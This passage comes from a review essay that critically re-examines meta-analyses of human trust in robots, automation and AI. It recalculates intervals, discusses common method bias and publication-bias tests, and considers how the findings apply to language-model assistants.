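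Reliability, the other performance factor in the table, has no clear effect, with an interval of about −0.22 to 0.07 in the full model. Li and colleagues define capability as how well the AI does the task and reliability as how consistently it does it, though they also coded a low error rate as reliability. They had not expected a clear benefit from reliability. Earlier research suggests that people think algorithms make systematic errors and humans make random ones, so consistency may not reassure them. The simple average for capability and reliability is 0.20, so a single performance factor combining them might have ranked sixth of eight.

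How capability was coded also limits what the result means for trust. An AI counts as capable only if people perceive it as better than humans at the task. All other AIs count as not capable, including those in studies that didn't specify how good the AI was. This coding suits an outcome that compares AI with humans, because people have an obvious reason to choose an AI that outperforms a human. It doesn't show how much more people would trust an aid if its reliability rose from 80% to 90% and no human alternative were available. Li and colleagues also count favourable beliefs about an AI's capability as a form of acceptance, so the predictor and the outcome partly overlap, as perceived ability and trust do.

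The order of the factors changes with the outcome and the setting. Anthropomorphism correlates positively with trust in Yu's data but is associated with lower acceptance here, and capability made more difference to acceptance in consumer tasks than in professional ones. The model leaves out attitude to technology and social influence, which both rank far above performance in Yu's data, so its result for capability can't show whether performance predicts trust more strongly than they do.

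### The strongest claim the evidence allows

Better performance usually makes people report more trust in a machine. For AI, the average effect is modest, about 0.3 standard deviations for the performance differences tested in experiments. Yu's figures imply that the middle 80% of the true experimental correlations run from about −0.02 to 0.32, so some improvements hardly affect trust and others have a medium-sized effect. People's trust in a machine is more closely related to their opinion of its ability than to their opinion of its benevolence or integrity, even if similar wording inflates the correlation. The pooled results do not establish that performance is the strongest predictor of trust, or that any other factor is stronger when both vary over realistic ranges.

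## Whether robots, automation and AI are trusted for different reasons

An average across all machines could hide differences in how much performance affects trust in each type. Those differences concern the reasons for trust, which are separate from how much people trust each type. Suppose people rate their trust in a delivery robot at 4 out of 7 and in a route-planning app at 5. If better reliability raises both ratings by half a point, people trust the app more, but reliability matters equally for both. If it raises the robot's rating to 5 and the app's only to 5.2, people still trust the app more, but reliability matters more for the robot.

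### Robots against automation

In the group comparisons, the machine's own characteristics have an average effect of 0.67 for robots, in the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, and 0.53 for automation, according to Schaefer and colleagues. The robot average comes from eight studies whose results have a variance of 0.15, so its random-effects standard error is √(0.15/8), or 0.14. Even if the automation average had no error at all, the interval for the difference would be

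0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.137, or −0.13 to 0.41.

The correlations show the opposite pattern, at 0.24 for robots and 0.41 for automation. Under the same generous assumption, the interval for that difference is −0.49 to 0.15. The pooling may also have dropped minus signs from the robot experiments' results. With the signs restored, the average for those experiments falls to 0.56, almost the same as for automation.

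None of this shows that the effects are equal. With eight robot studies, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.38, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

A clear difference would also be hard to interpret, because the size of an effect depends on how far apart experimenters set their conditions. If the gaps between conditions were about a quarter wider in the robot experiments, that alone would raise an effect of 0.53 to 0.67. The meta-analyses appeared five years apart, and their studies used different tasks and participants. Hancock and colleagues counted a robot's slow movement as performance, but another team might have coded it as an attribute.

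AI is even harder to compare with robots and automation because its definition varies. Yu defines AI as software that can learn, which excludes conventional warehouse robots and rule-based algorithms. But the search terms include "expert system", which an appendix describes as early AI that uses if-then rules. They don't include "robot" or "automation", so the search would have missed a robot study that never mentioned AI or a similar term. This may be one reason Yu has so few results on robots.

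### Comparisons inside one meta-analysis

Comparing machine types within one meta-analysis is fairer than comparing them across several, because the same people searched for the studies and coded them by the same rules. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kaplan and colleagues, compares chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms in this way. Yu compared robotic, virtual and embedded AI, and found that they differed most in how strongly attitude to AI correlates with trust, at 0.77 for robotic AI, 0.28 for virtual AI and 0.12 for embedded AI.

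Little of that difference remains without the robots. The gap of 0.16 between virtual and embedded AI has an interval of about −0.04 to 0.36, which includes zero. The gap of 0.65 between robotic and embedded AI is too large to attribute to chance, but it depends on three results with 213 participants, and those studies may have something in common besides using robots. For example, Yu counts general trust in AI as an attitude to AI. If the robot studies measured that, their correlations would be high whatever the form of the machine.

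Experience with AI also has a higher correlation with trust for virtual AI than for embedded AI. This may really be a difference between surveys and experiments:

| Studies of experience with AI | k | Participants | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI | 6 | 2,451 | 0.39 |
| Correlational studies | 5 | 2,073 | 0.47 |
| Embedded AI | 17 | 4,075 | 0.09 |
| Experiments | 19 | 4,851 | 0.09 |

The virtual group looks much like the correlational group, and the embedded group much like the experiments. Suppose all five correlational studies were about virtual AI, such as voice assistants that people already had at home. The sixth virtual study would then have 378 participants and a correlation of

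(0.39 × 2,451 − 0.47 × 2,073)/378 = −0.05,

which would not be unusual among the experiments. Yu's published numbers can't confirm this overlap, but they fit it well. A regression that included study design and type of AI together could separate the two, if the studies overlap less than this.

Yu's table of results by type of AI lists only the factors for which the types differed. Performance, transparency and anthropomorphism are not listed, although performance has 68 results and transparency 66. This is mild evidence that these factors matter about equally for chatbots and for algorithms without a body. We can conclude little about robots, which may have had too few results to test.

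### Robots, chatbots and algorithms in customer service

A much larger data set comes from marketing. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 experiments that compared customers' responses to a machine and to a human employee. The responses include perceived warmth, satisfaction and purchases as well as trust. A negative correlation means customers responded better to the human.

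The average is −0.17 for robots, −0.12 for chatbots and −0.11 for algorithms. Robots do worst mainly because customers find them less warm and less human. The three types don't differ significantly in customers' appraisals of the agent, the category that would most naturally include trust.

Gelbrich and colleagues then estimated, separately for each type, which conditions narrow or widen the gap between machine and human. They conclude that these conditions are specific to each type, mainly because a condition is significant for one type and not for another. Deeks and colleagues warn against this inference. The standard errors that Gelbrich and colleagues publish allow a direct test of whether the types differ. In the table, a positive number means that the condition favours the machine, and the last column gives the largest difference between any two types.

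| Condition | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms | Widest difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like look, per point on a 9-point scale | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Has a name | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.18 (−0.06 to 0.42) |
| Practical purpose, not pleasure | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.47) |
| Customer seeks self-improvement | −0.39 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.45 (0.28 to 0.62) |
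| Embarrassing situation | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 (0.09 to 0.70) |
| Machine replaces an expert | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.13 (−0.18 to 0.45) |
| Bad outcome for the customer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |

Picking the widest difference in each row makes it easier to find a difference by chance, so the result for embarrassment is borderline. The differences for human-like look, practical purpose and self-improvement are large enough to hold up despite this. Gelbrich and colleagues also write that replacing an expert harms only algorithms, but this claim doesn't hold up, because the estimate for robots is two-thirds as large as the one for algorithms and much less precise.

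A human-like look helps robots but harms chatbots. This result is the most relevant to trust, because designers control how human-like a product looks. For chatbots the relation is U-shaped, with a low point, calculated from the published coefficients, at 0.209/(2 × 0.018), or about 5.8 on the scale of 1 to 9. A chatbot with a cartoonish face therefore does worse than one with a plain icon, and one with a more realistic face does somewhat better than the cartoonish one.

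These estimates compare the machine with a human, so a condition can favour the machine by making the human less welcome. Someone buying an antifungal cream may trust the chatbot no more than usual and just want to avoid the cashier.

### When people prefer AI, and what a body changes

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also compared responses to AI and to humans. Their meta-analysis covers 163 studies with over 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual.

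The averages fit this. When Qin and colleagues split the decisions at the median of each dimension, people preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.30) where it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. In the other three groups, they preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.70 standard deviations. Believing that a machine is capable is therefore not enough to make people prefer it, at least when a human could do the job.

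Qin and colleagues also found that people favour AI more when it is a tangible robot than when it is an algorithm. Several other meta-analyses suggest the opposite. Gelbrich and colleagues found that robots were furthest behind humans, and say this agrees with the results of Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), who pooled 440 effect sizes on consumers' reactions to AI. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that tourists are more averse to AI when it has a body or looks very human.

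The tasks could explain part of the conflict. Qin and colleagues list more than 80 articles, but only about eight have titles that point to a physical robot. Three of those concern restaurants, hotels or other customer service, where personal treatment may matter little. At least eight of the other articles concern hiring, where applicants may want someone to consider them as individuals. This difference in tasks could make robots look more welcome than algorithms in this sample. The choice of outcome may matter too. In the marketing data, the robots' disadvantage is largest for how human the agent seems, which researchers studying decisions often have no reason to measure.

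The same list includes a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues that compares trust in humans with trust in automation, and a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues on trust in and reliance on automation. Both count here as studies of AI. Some of the evidence on "AI" is therefore also evidence on "automation", which would hide any real difference between the two.

Whichever way people lean, a preference for robots or for algorithms doesn't reveal what their trust in either depends on.

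### Experiments that compare machine types directly

The best evidence would come from experiments that vary the type of machine and keep its behaviour the same. For example, a robot and a screen could give identical advice, which would be right 90% of the time for half the people using each machine and 70% of the time for the other half. If reliability matters more for robots, the gap in trust between 90% and 70% will be wider among people using the robot. An experiment that only swaps the robot for a tablet, like one of those McKenna and colleagues pooled, can show which machine people trust more but not why.

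Such comparisons seem uncommon. Only one of the 327 experiments in the marketing data reported separate effects for two of the three machine types. Yu notes that researchers have mostly treated an AI's physical form as a background condition, perhaps because developers fix it early and it is hard to change for an experiment.

Size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 between two effects, the gap between the robot and automation averages, researchers would need about

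4 × (2.8/0.14)² = 1,600 people in each of the four groups,

or 6,400 in all. A difference of 0.30 would still require about 1,400. Gegoff and colleagues' experiment on reliability had 193 participants.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* comes closer than most to a direct test. In its two studies, participants judged scenarios about various AI applications. One study varied how well the AI performed and the other varied its integrity. Better performance and greater integrity both raised trust across a range of applications. People who were generally readier to trust machines also reported more trust in every application in the integrity study, but in the performance study they did so consistently only when the AI performed well.

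So the same factors appear to affect trust in the same direction for different kinds of AI. Their effects could still differ in strength, but because each application involved its own task, such a difference could come from the task rather than the AI.

### Real differences or different studies

There are good reasons to expect some real differences. A robot has a visible body that can hurt someone, while a chatbot consists mainly of words, so appearance could easily matter more for one than for the other. The marketing data support this. A direct test with several dozen studies on each side found that a human-like look had opposite effects.

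However, the types of machine also appear in different settings. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that other people are usually near a robot, so it doesn't spare customers embarrassment. They give a similar explanation for robots' poor results with customers who seek self-improvement, since a robot teacher may correct a learner in front of a class. If they are right, the important difference is the audience, and a robot in a private booth might do as well as a chatbot.

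The evidence for real differences is therefore strongest for human-like appearance, although the outcome measured there is customers' overall response, not just trust. Performance is the factor with the most data, and none of these comparisons shows that it matters more for any one of robots, automation or AI than for the others. McGrath and colleagues' claim that trust has different sources in different technologies may be true of some attributes, but the pooled results don't support it as a general rule.

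## Weaknesses in the underlying studies and in the pooling

If most studies share a flaw, pooling more of them makes the average more precise without making it more accurate. Experiments and surveys on trust in machines share several flaws, and some ways of pooling their results add others.

### One questionnaire after a short session

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues pointed out that researchers measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people about it once, after an interaction. The Army version of their paper lists the trust measure used in every paper they pooled, and all the measures are questionnaires. Hancock and colleagues recommended adding trust games, in which people decide how much to invest, and physiological measures such as those related to the hormone oxytocin.

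What people report can differ from what they do, even within one experiment. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

A single rating also can't show how trust develops, although the Army report and the 2016 meta-analysis of automation both have "development" in their titles. Asking people for a rating before the session as well would help, and experiments would need fewer participants. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half (0.7²) of the variation between people that obscures an effect, so the experiment needs only about half as many participants.

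Most experimental sessions are too short for participants to see rare failures. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses, about 95% (0.999⁵⁰) of the people who use it 50 times will never see it fail. Experimenters therefore tend to test much less reliable machines, such as the 65% and 90% reliable aids in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment. The pooled effects may not apply to more reliable machines, such as an autopilot that fails once a year.

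### Small samples and low stakes

The 11 experimental studies in the 2011 robot meta-analysis had 1,567 participants, an average of about 142 per study. For a study of that size with two equal groups, the standard error of d is about √(2/71), or 0.17. If the true effect were 0.30, roughly the average effect of AI performance on trust in experiments, the study would have a 43% chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would require about 350 participants.

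Many of the laboratory studies recruited students, while research on AI has moved largely online. About 88% of the participants included in Yu's average for performance took part online. Online samples, which often consist of paid survey workers, can be more varied than a class of students, but the participants may only read about an AI or see pictures of it.

Whether a study is run online or offline may matter most for research on risk. Yu finds that a task's risk correlates with trust at 0.59 in offline studies (interval 0.24 to 0.93) but only 0.02 in online ones (−0.09 to 0.13). The wide offline interval suggests very few studies, so the difference is tentative. Online participants usually have to imagine the risk, which may explain the difference.

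Even in a laboratory, participants seldom have much to lose. In Leichtmann and colleagues' virtual mushroom hunt, for example, they faced no risk of poisoning. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so ratings from such experiments may be closer to a general opinion of the machine than to trust. Hancock and colleagues write that operators almost always avoid a robot if its risks seem to outweigh its benefits, a decision that few participants in experiments face.

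### When one person rates both cause and effect

In many surveys, the same person rates both the machine and their trust in it. Suppose four people rate a robot's dependability and their trust in it from 1 to 7, and answer (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (5, 5). The two ratings are uncorrelated. Four more people hold the same opinions but add a point to every answer, giving (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6). Across all eight people, dependability and trust now correlate at 0.20, only because the second group rates everything higher.

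That habit accounts for 20% of the variation in each rating, which is realistic. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) summarises seven analyses of questionnaires and other measures from business, social science and health research. On average, 41% of the variation came from what the researchers wanted to measure, 24% from the method of measurement and 33% from random error.

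If the method affects both ratings in the same way, these figures imply that the observed correlation will be about

0.41 × the true correlation + 0.24.

A true correlation of zero would appear as 0.24, and one of 0.30 as 0.36. But a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.53, because random error lowers it more than the shared method raises it.

Yu corrects for unreliable measurement, which removes the effect of random error but not that of the shared habit. Common reliability statistics count the habit as consistency, so they would class 41% + 24% = 65% of the variation as reliable. The correction would then raise the observed correlation from 0.36 to 0.36/0.65 = 0.55, although the true correlation is 0.30.

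Podsakoff and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider the problem exaggerated, or even an urban legend. Its size varies, with the method's share ranging from 18% to 32% in the seven analyses. A shared method can also hide a relation if it affects the two ratings differently.

According to *On the efficacy of psychological separation to address common method variance* (Rubenstein, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the most popular remedies are to collect the two measures at different times or from different sources. Researchers studying trust could measure reliability from the machine's error log, or have one group of users rate how dependable several robots are and another group rate how much they trust the same robots.

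### Many correlations from few papers

The 2011 robot meta-analysis pools 69 correlations from 10 papers, and 26 of the correlations come from Ross's dissertation. Results from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so the 69 correlations contain less information than they would if each came from a separate study.

The correlations that Hancock and colleagues list have a simple average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.33/√69 = 0.04 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.25. To allow for the resemblance, an analyst can multiply the squared standard error by the design effect,

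1 + (m − 1) × c.

Here c is the correlation between results from the same paper, which an analysis of variance of the 69 values puts at about 0.42. The number of results per paper, m, averages 6.9, but large papers do more damage than that average suggests. The right value is the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, 939/69 = 13.6. The design effect is then

1 + 12.6 × 0.42 = 6.3.

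The standard error was therefore too small by a factor of √6.3, or 2.5. The 69 correlations provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the corrected interval is −0.03 to 0.36.

This correction still gives Ross's dissertation 26 times the weight of a paper with one result. A multilevel model avoids this by separating the variation between papers from the variation within them. In these data the variance is about 0.050 between papers and 0.069 within them, so the average of m results from one paper has a variance of 0.050 + 0.069/m. That is 0.053 for Ross's dissertation and 0.119 for a paper with one result, so the dissertation gets only about 2.3 times as much weight.

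The model's assumption about how results within a paper are related could still be wrong. Robust variance estimation guards against this by calculating the standard error from how far each paper's results lie from the pooled average. It needs a small-sample correction when there are only a few papers, as here.

| How the 69 correlations are pooled | Average r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As 69 independent results | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
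| With the design effect | 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Multilevel model | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 |
| Multilevel model with robust variance | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.46 |

These figures ignore differences in sample size because the appendix doesn't list sample sizes. They illustrate the problem but don't show that Hancock and colleagues made this mistake. The team counted 10 studies, wrote that their software could handle dependent effect sizes, and reported an average of 0.26, close to the multilevel result. Their interval was too narrow mainly because they assumed a single true effect.

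A sound statistical model can't make up for a shortage of studies. In Yu's meta-analysis, removing one outlying study lowers the average correlation between users' emotions and trust from 0.34 to 0.07.

### Broad categories, shared studies and shared authors

Averaging across a broad category can hide a clear result within it. In the 2011 experiments, the average effect of a robot's attributes was 0.47. Three of the studies behind that figure compared a robot in the same room with one that people saw remotely or on a screen. People trusted the robot in the room more in all three, and the simple average of the three effects is 0.95.

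The "robot type" category in Hancock and colleagues' analysis also includes comparisons that have little to do with a robot's design. In one study, people trusted a robot more than a human partner, with effects of up to 1.20. In another, people trusted a human operator more than a robot with no apparent operator, with effects as low as −0.94. A designer can't use the average of these effects to decide whether to change a robot's size or shape.

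Agreement between meta-analyses is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they can share studies. If two meta-analyses each pool 30 equally weighted studies and share 15 of them, their averages will correlate at 0.5 because of the shared data alone, so they will tend to agree even if both are wrong.

Peter Hancock is an author of four of the best-known meta-analyses. These are the 2011 one on robots, the one on automation by Schaefer and colleagues, *Evolving Trust in Robots* and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Several of his coauthors also worked on Hancock and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of trust between people. The results are easier to compare because the team sorts factors in similar ways. But a doubtful classification can carry over from one meta-analysis to the next, and the team's repeated use of the same three categories is not independent support for them.

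McKenna and colleagues provide a more independent test. They used the 2011 search as a guide but included only papers published from January 2011 to June 2020, so their studies don't overlap with the earlier ones, though they may overlap with those in the 2021 update.

### What tests for missing studies can detect

Selective publication does the most harm when studies are small. In an experiment with two groups of 71, d must be at least 0.33 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.30 and journals publish only significant positive results, the published effects will average about 0.45.

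Egger's test checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias but can also have other causes. The test is highly significant (z = 4.52) in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which concerns programming. However, heterogeneity is near 99%, so real differences between the studies could explain the result.

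Trim-and-fill can disagree with Egger's test. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, uses a three-level model with robust standard errors. For one of its two outcomes, Egger's test shows larger effects in smaller experiments (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill adds no studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same conflict and attributes the Egger result to heterogeneity and a small sample. That explanation may be right, but the lack of studies added by trim-and-fill is weak evidence that none are missing.

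Atf and Lewis judge publication bias by looking at the funnel plot. They take its symmetry, and the fact that most points fall inside the funnel, as signs of little bias. The number of points inside depends mainly on heterogeneity, so it is weak evidence of whether studies are missing.

Yu reports an Egger test with z = −0.17 and p = 0.086, which don't match. A z of −0.17 gives a p of about 0.87, while a p of 0.086 requires a z of about −1.7, so one of them probably has a misplaced decimal point. Either way, the result isn't significant at the usual threshold, and a negative z would mean that smaller studies found smaller effects, the opposite of what publication bias usually produces. Trim-and-fill estimates that no studies are missing, but the standard error is 12.89, so the true number could be as high as 25.

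Yu also calculates that it would take 1,374,366 unpublished null results to make the overall effect non-significant. The usual formula for this fail-safe number is

(sum of the z values)²/2.71 − number of results.

If Yu's figure counts all 592 effect sizes, their average z is about 3.3. The same average from 120 independent studies would give a fail-safe number of only about 56,000, because it grows with the square of the number of results.

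Neither figure is very informative when effects vary as widely as they do here. A large fail-safe number shows that the correlations are not all zero, which is obvious when one of them is 0.70. It doesn't show whether any particular factor matters, or how much selective publication has inflated that factor's average correlation. The calculation also assumes that the missing results average zero, although some could be negative.

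Newer methods estimate directly how much publication bias inflates the average effect. A selection model estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and adjusts for it. PET-PEESE fits a line through the effects and uses it to predict the effect in a study with no sampling error. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, combines both methods and puts the probability of publication bias at 27%. The adjusted average effect is 0.50, but its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72, which shows how uncertain such adjustments are.

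All these methods use only the studies that analysts include. Yu decided not to search for unpublished work partly because the tests showed no bias. But of 171 articles that otherwise qualified, 67 (39%) lacked usable statistics, and researchers often leave out the details of non-significant results. If those 67 articles had an average effect of zero and the same weight as the others, the correlation for performance would fall from 0.24 to about 0.15. This assumption is pessimistic, but the tests can't rule it out.

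Analysts can sometimes recover results from articles that report inadequate statistics. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) excluded 25 articles for this reason, then found that 16 of them contained enough information to approximate an effect size. Adding these approximations did not change the main results.

### In defence of the meta-analyses

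The first meta-analysts acknowledged that they had few studies to pool. Hancock and colleagues warned in 2011 that their results might change and named the subjects that researchers had neglected. A conventional review would have had the same gaps and would not have shown how much evidence supported each conclusion. Critics can check the 2011 averages only because the team published every effect size.

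Later work corrects some of these problems. Yu pools 120 studies, allows for differences between them and tests four moderators. Most of Yu's averages don't change significantly with publication year, so they don't seem to depend on the oldest studies. McKenna and colleagues use a multilevel model. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in the original studies, and correcting them will require longer experiments with real stakes and records of what people do.

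### Checks for the next meta-analysis

1. Count the papers behind each average, and see whether it changes much when the largest or most extreme one is left out.
2. Look for a prediction interval as well as a confidence interval.
3. If papers supply several results each, check for a multilevel model or robust standard errors.
4. Find out whether experimenters varied the factor or participants rated it, and whether the same people also rated their trust.
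5. Read the list of comparisons in a category before relying on its name.
6. See how many papers were dropped for missing statistics, and whether the analysts tried to recover them.
7. Compare the included studies with those in earlier meta-analyses before treating agreement as confirmation.
8. Recalculate a few published numbers, such as a p-value from its z.

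## Whether the findings hold for language-model assistants

The older meta-analyses contain almost no data on assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write new text. As of late 2026, they answer questions, draft documents, write code and complete long tasks on their own, and more than a billion people use them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose assistant for health information or advice in the past year.

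### What is different about assistants

An alarm or a route planner does one job, with an error rate that an experimenter can set and a user can learn. An assistant has a different error rate for each kind of request. Suppose it is right 98% of the time about grammar and 60% of the time about case law. A user who asks nine grammar questions for every legal one gets right answers 94% of the time, while a user who asks equal numbers of both gets them 79% of the time. Two people with the same assistant may therefore experience different reliability, unlike the nurses who shared one medication robot, so differences in their trust need not come from the users themselves.

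The finding that better performance raises trust may also not hold for assistants, because their errors are hard to see. In many experiments on decision aids, participants learn the right answer after every trial, but someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction usually doesn't. Suppose people notice one error in five. After 50 questions, 61% of those whose assistant is right 95% of the time would have noticed no errors, compared with 90% of those whose assistant is right 99% of the time. Many people don't look for errors either. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on language models' output without verifying it.

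Assistants' confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, often match correct answers in tone and fluency, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. This undermines the division between performance factors and attribute factors. A robot's face has little to do with how well it carries boxes, but an assistant's prose is both its product and its appearance, so people may judge its accuracy by its style. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier research in which people responded more to the consistency of an assistant's answers than to their correctness.

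People use assistants for months, and a general readiness to trust machines matters less as they gain experience. The pooled correlation between this readiness and trust comes mostly from short studies, so it may be a poor guide to how much habitual users trust an assistant.

### Pooled evidence on adoption and trust

The largest body of pooled evidence on ChatGPT is about adoption. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. Its outcome is people's intention to use ChatGPT, not their trust in it.

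*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has trust as its outcome and covers 65 articles with 44,803 participants. But the articles date from 2015 to July 2024, and the analysis accepted any AI assistant that can hold a conversation by text or voice, including shopping chatbots and voice assistants. The paper doesn't report results for language models separately.

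| Factor | Correlation with trust in AI assistants (Zhang and colleagues) | Correlation with intention to use ChatGPT (Santini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Social presence | 0.44 | – |
| Performance | 0.43 | – |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.28 | – |
| Perceived risk | −0.34 | – |
| Credibility | – | 0.60 |
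| Attitude to ChatGPT | – | 0.58 |
| Enjoyment | – | 0.52 |

Credibility is the closest measure to trust in the ChatGPT data. Santini and colleagues define it as how trustworthy and accurate people find the output. It has the highest correlation with intention, but that correlation is only 0.11 higher than the one for ease of use, the weakest factor. The interval for this difference is about −0.03 to 0.25 if the two averages are independent. The correlation for credibility also varies between studies, and its published interval implies a prediction interval from about zero to 0.89.

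A high correlation with adoption doesn't show that a factor raises trust. People may plan to use ChatGPT because it is easy, entertaining or popular, and still doubt its answers. Most of the data also come from soon after ChatGPT's release. Santini and colleagues point out that novelty and social influence may have mattered more then than they do once a tool becomes routine. They conclude that their tests rule out publication bias, but they searched only for published English-language articles in business fields, and the Egger test for ease of use was close to significant (p = 0.053).

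The correlation of 0.43 between performance and trust is slightly higher than Yu's 0.36 for correlational studies of AI and much higher than the 0.15 for experiments. Zhang and colleagues combine surveys and experiments. When an article gave only a standardised regression coefficient, β, they estimated the correlation as 0.98β + 0.05, or as 0.98β − 0.05 if β was negative. These estimates can be fairly inaccurate because β depends on which other predictors are in the model.

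Their comparison of settings is more relevant to a machine with many uses. Performance correlates with trust at 0.58 in practical settings, such as health care and finance, but at 0.29 in settings they class as pleasure-oriented, such as retail and the home. Anthropomorphism shows the reverse pattern, correlating with trust at 0.16 in practical settings and 0.35 in pleasure-oriented ones. People may use the same language model for both purposes, so there may be no single ranking of the factors that affect trust in it.

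The findings on culture are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger link between usefulness and trust in Eastern countries (0.69) than in Western ones (0.23). Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, pooled 40 publications on chatbots up to December 2024 and found that link to be stronger in Western countries. In both meta-analyses, anthropomorphism matters more in the East.

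*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) presents a structural model based on 40 studies of AI in general, again with the intention to use AI as the outcome. In this model, people who expect AI to be useful and to perform well trust and like it more, and therefore intend to use it. Santini and colleagues reverse the order, with credibility affecting usefulness, and survey correlations can't show which order is right.

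### Measuring trust in a language model

Chatbots, including ChatGPT, have overtaken robots as the main subject of research on trust in AI. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) reviewed 40 articles and found that they defined and measured trust inconsistently. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI and distinguished trust in AI as a human-like partner, as a technology and as the product of a provider. A high trust rating for ChatGPT may therefore reflect trust in its provider, OpenAI, rather than in the chatbot itself.

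In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a scale that measures trust in language models. They wrote eight statements, tested them on respondents simulated by GPT-4, and then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used a language model. The final scale has six statements in two groups, which they call closeness with language models and reliance on them.

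The second name is confusing because the statements measure attitudes rather than behaviour. The split is also debatable, since the two groups correlated at 0.77 in the exploratory analysis and two of the three criteria favoured a single factor. De Duro and colleagues chose two factors partly because theory distinguishes emotional from reasoned trust. Agreeing with one statement they kept, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", counts as trust, but a person who overrules the model every day could also agree with it.

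Studies of coding assistants often don't use questionnaires to measure trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise software researchers for equating trust with the share of suggestions that programmers accept. Many developers use these tools while distrusting their accuracy, so a future meta-analyst should treat acceptance rates as a measure of reliance rather than trust.

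### Older findings that hold

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports the same pattern in people who looked up information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, each extra unit of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of ending up with the right answer (coefficient −0.37, p = 0.028). When its first answer was right, more trust was associated with better results.

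*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that explanations from language models still make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. It also finds that noticing an inconsistency in an explanation makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

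Palod and colleagues tested several forms of explanation on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each was correct and earned 25 cents for every right judgement. Each of the five groups had about 25 people. The shares of wrong answers accepted follow from the published accuracy figures:

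| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

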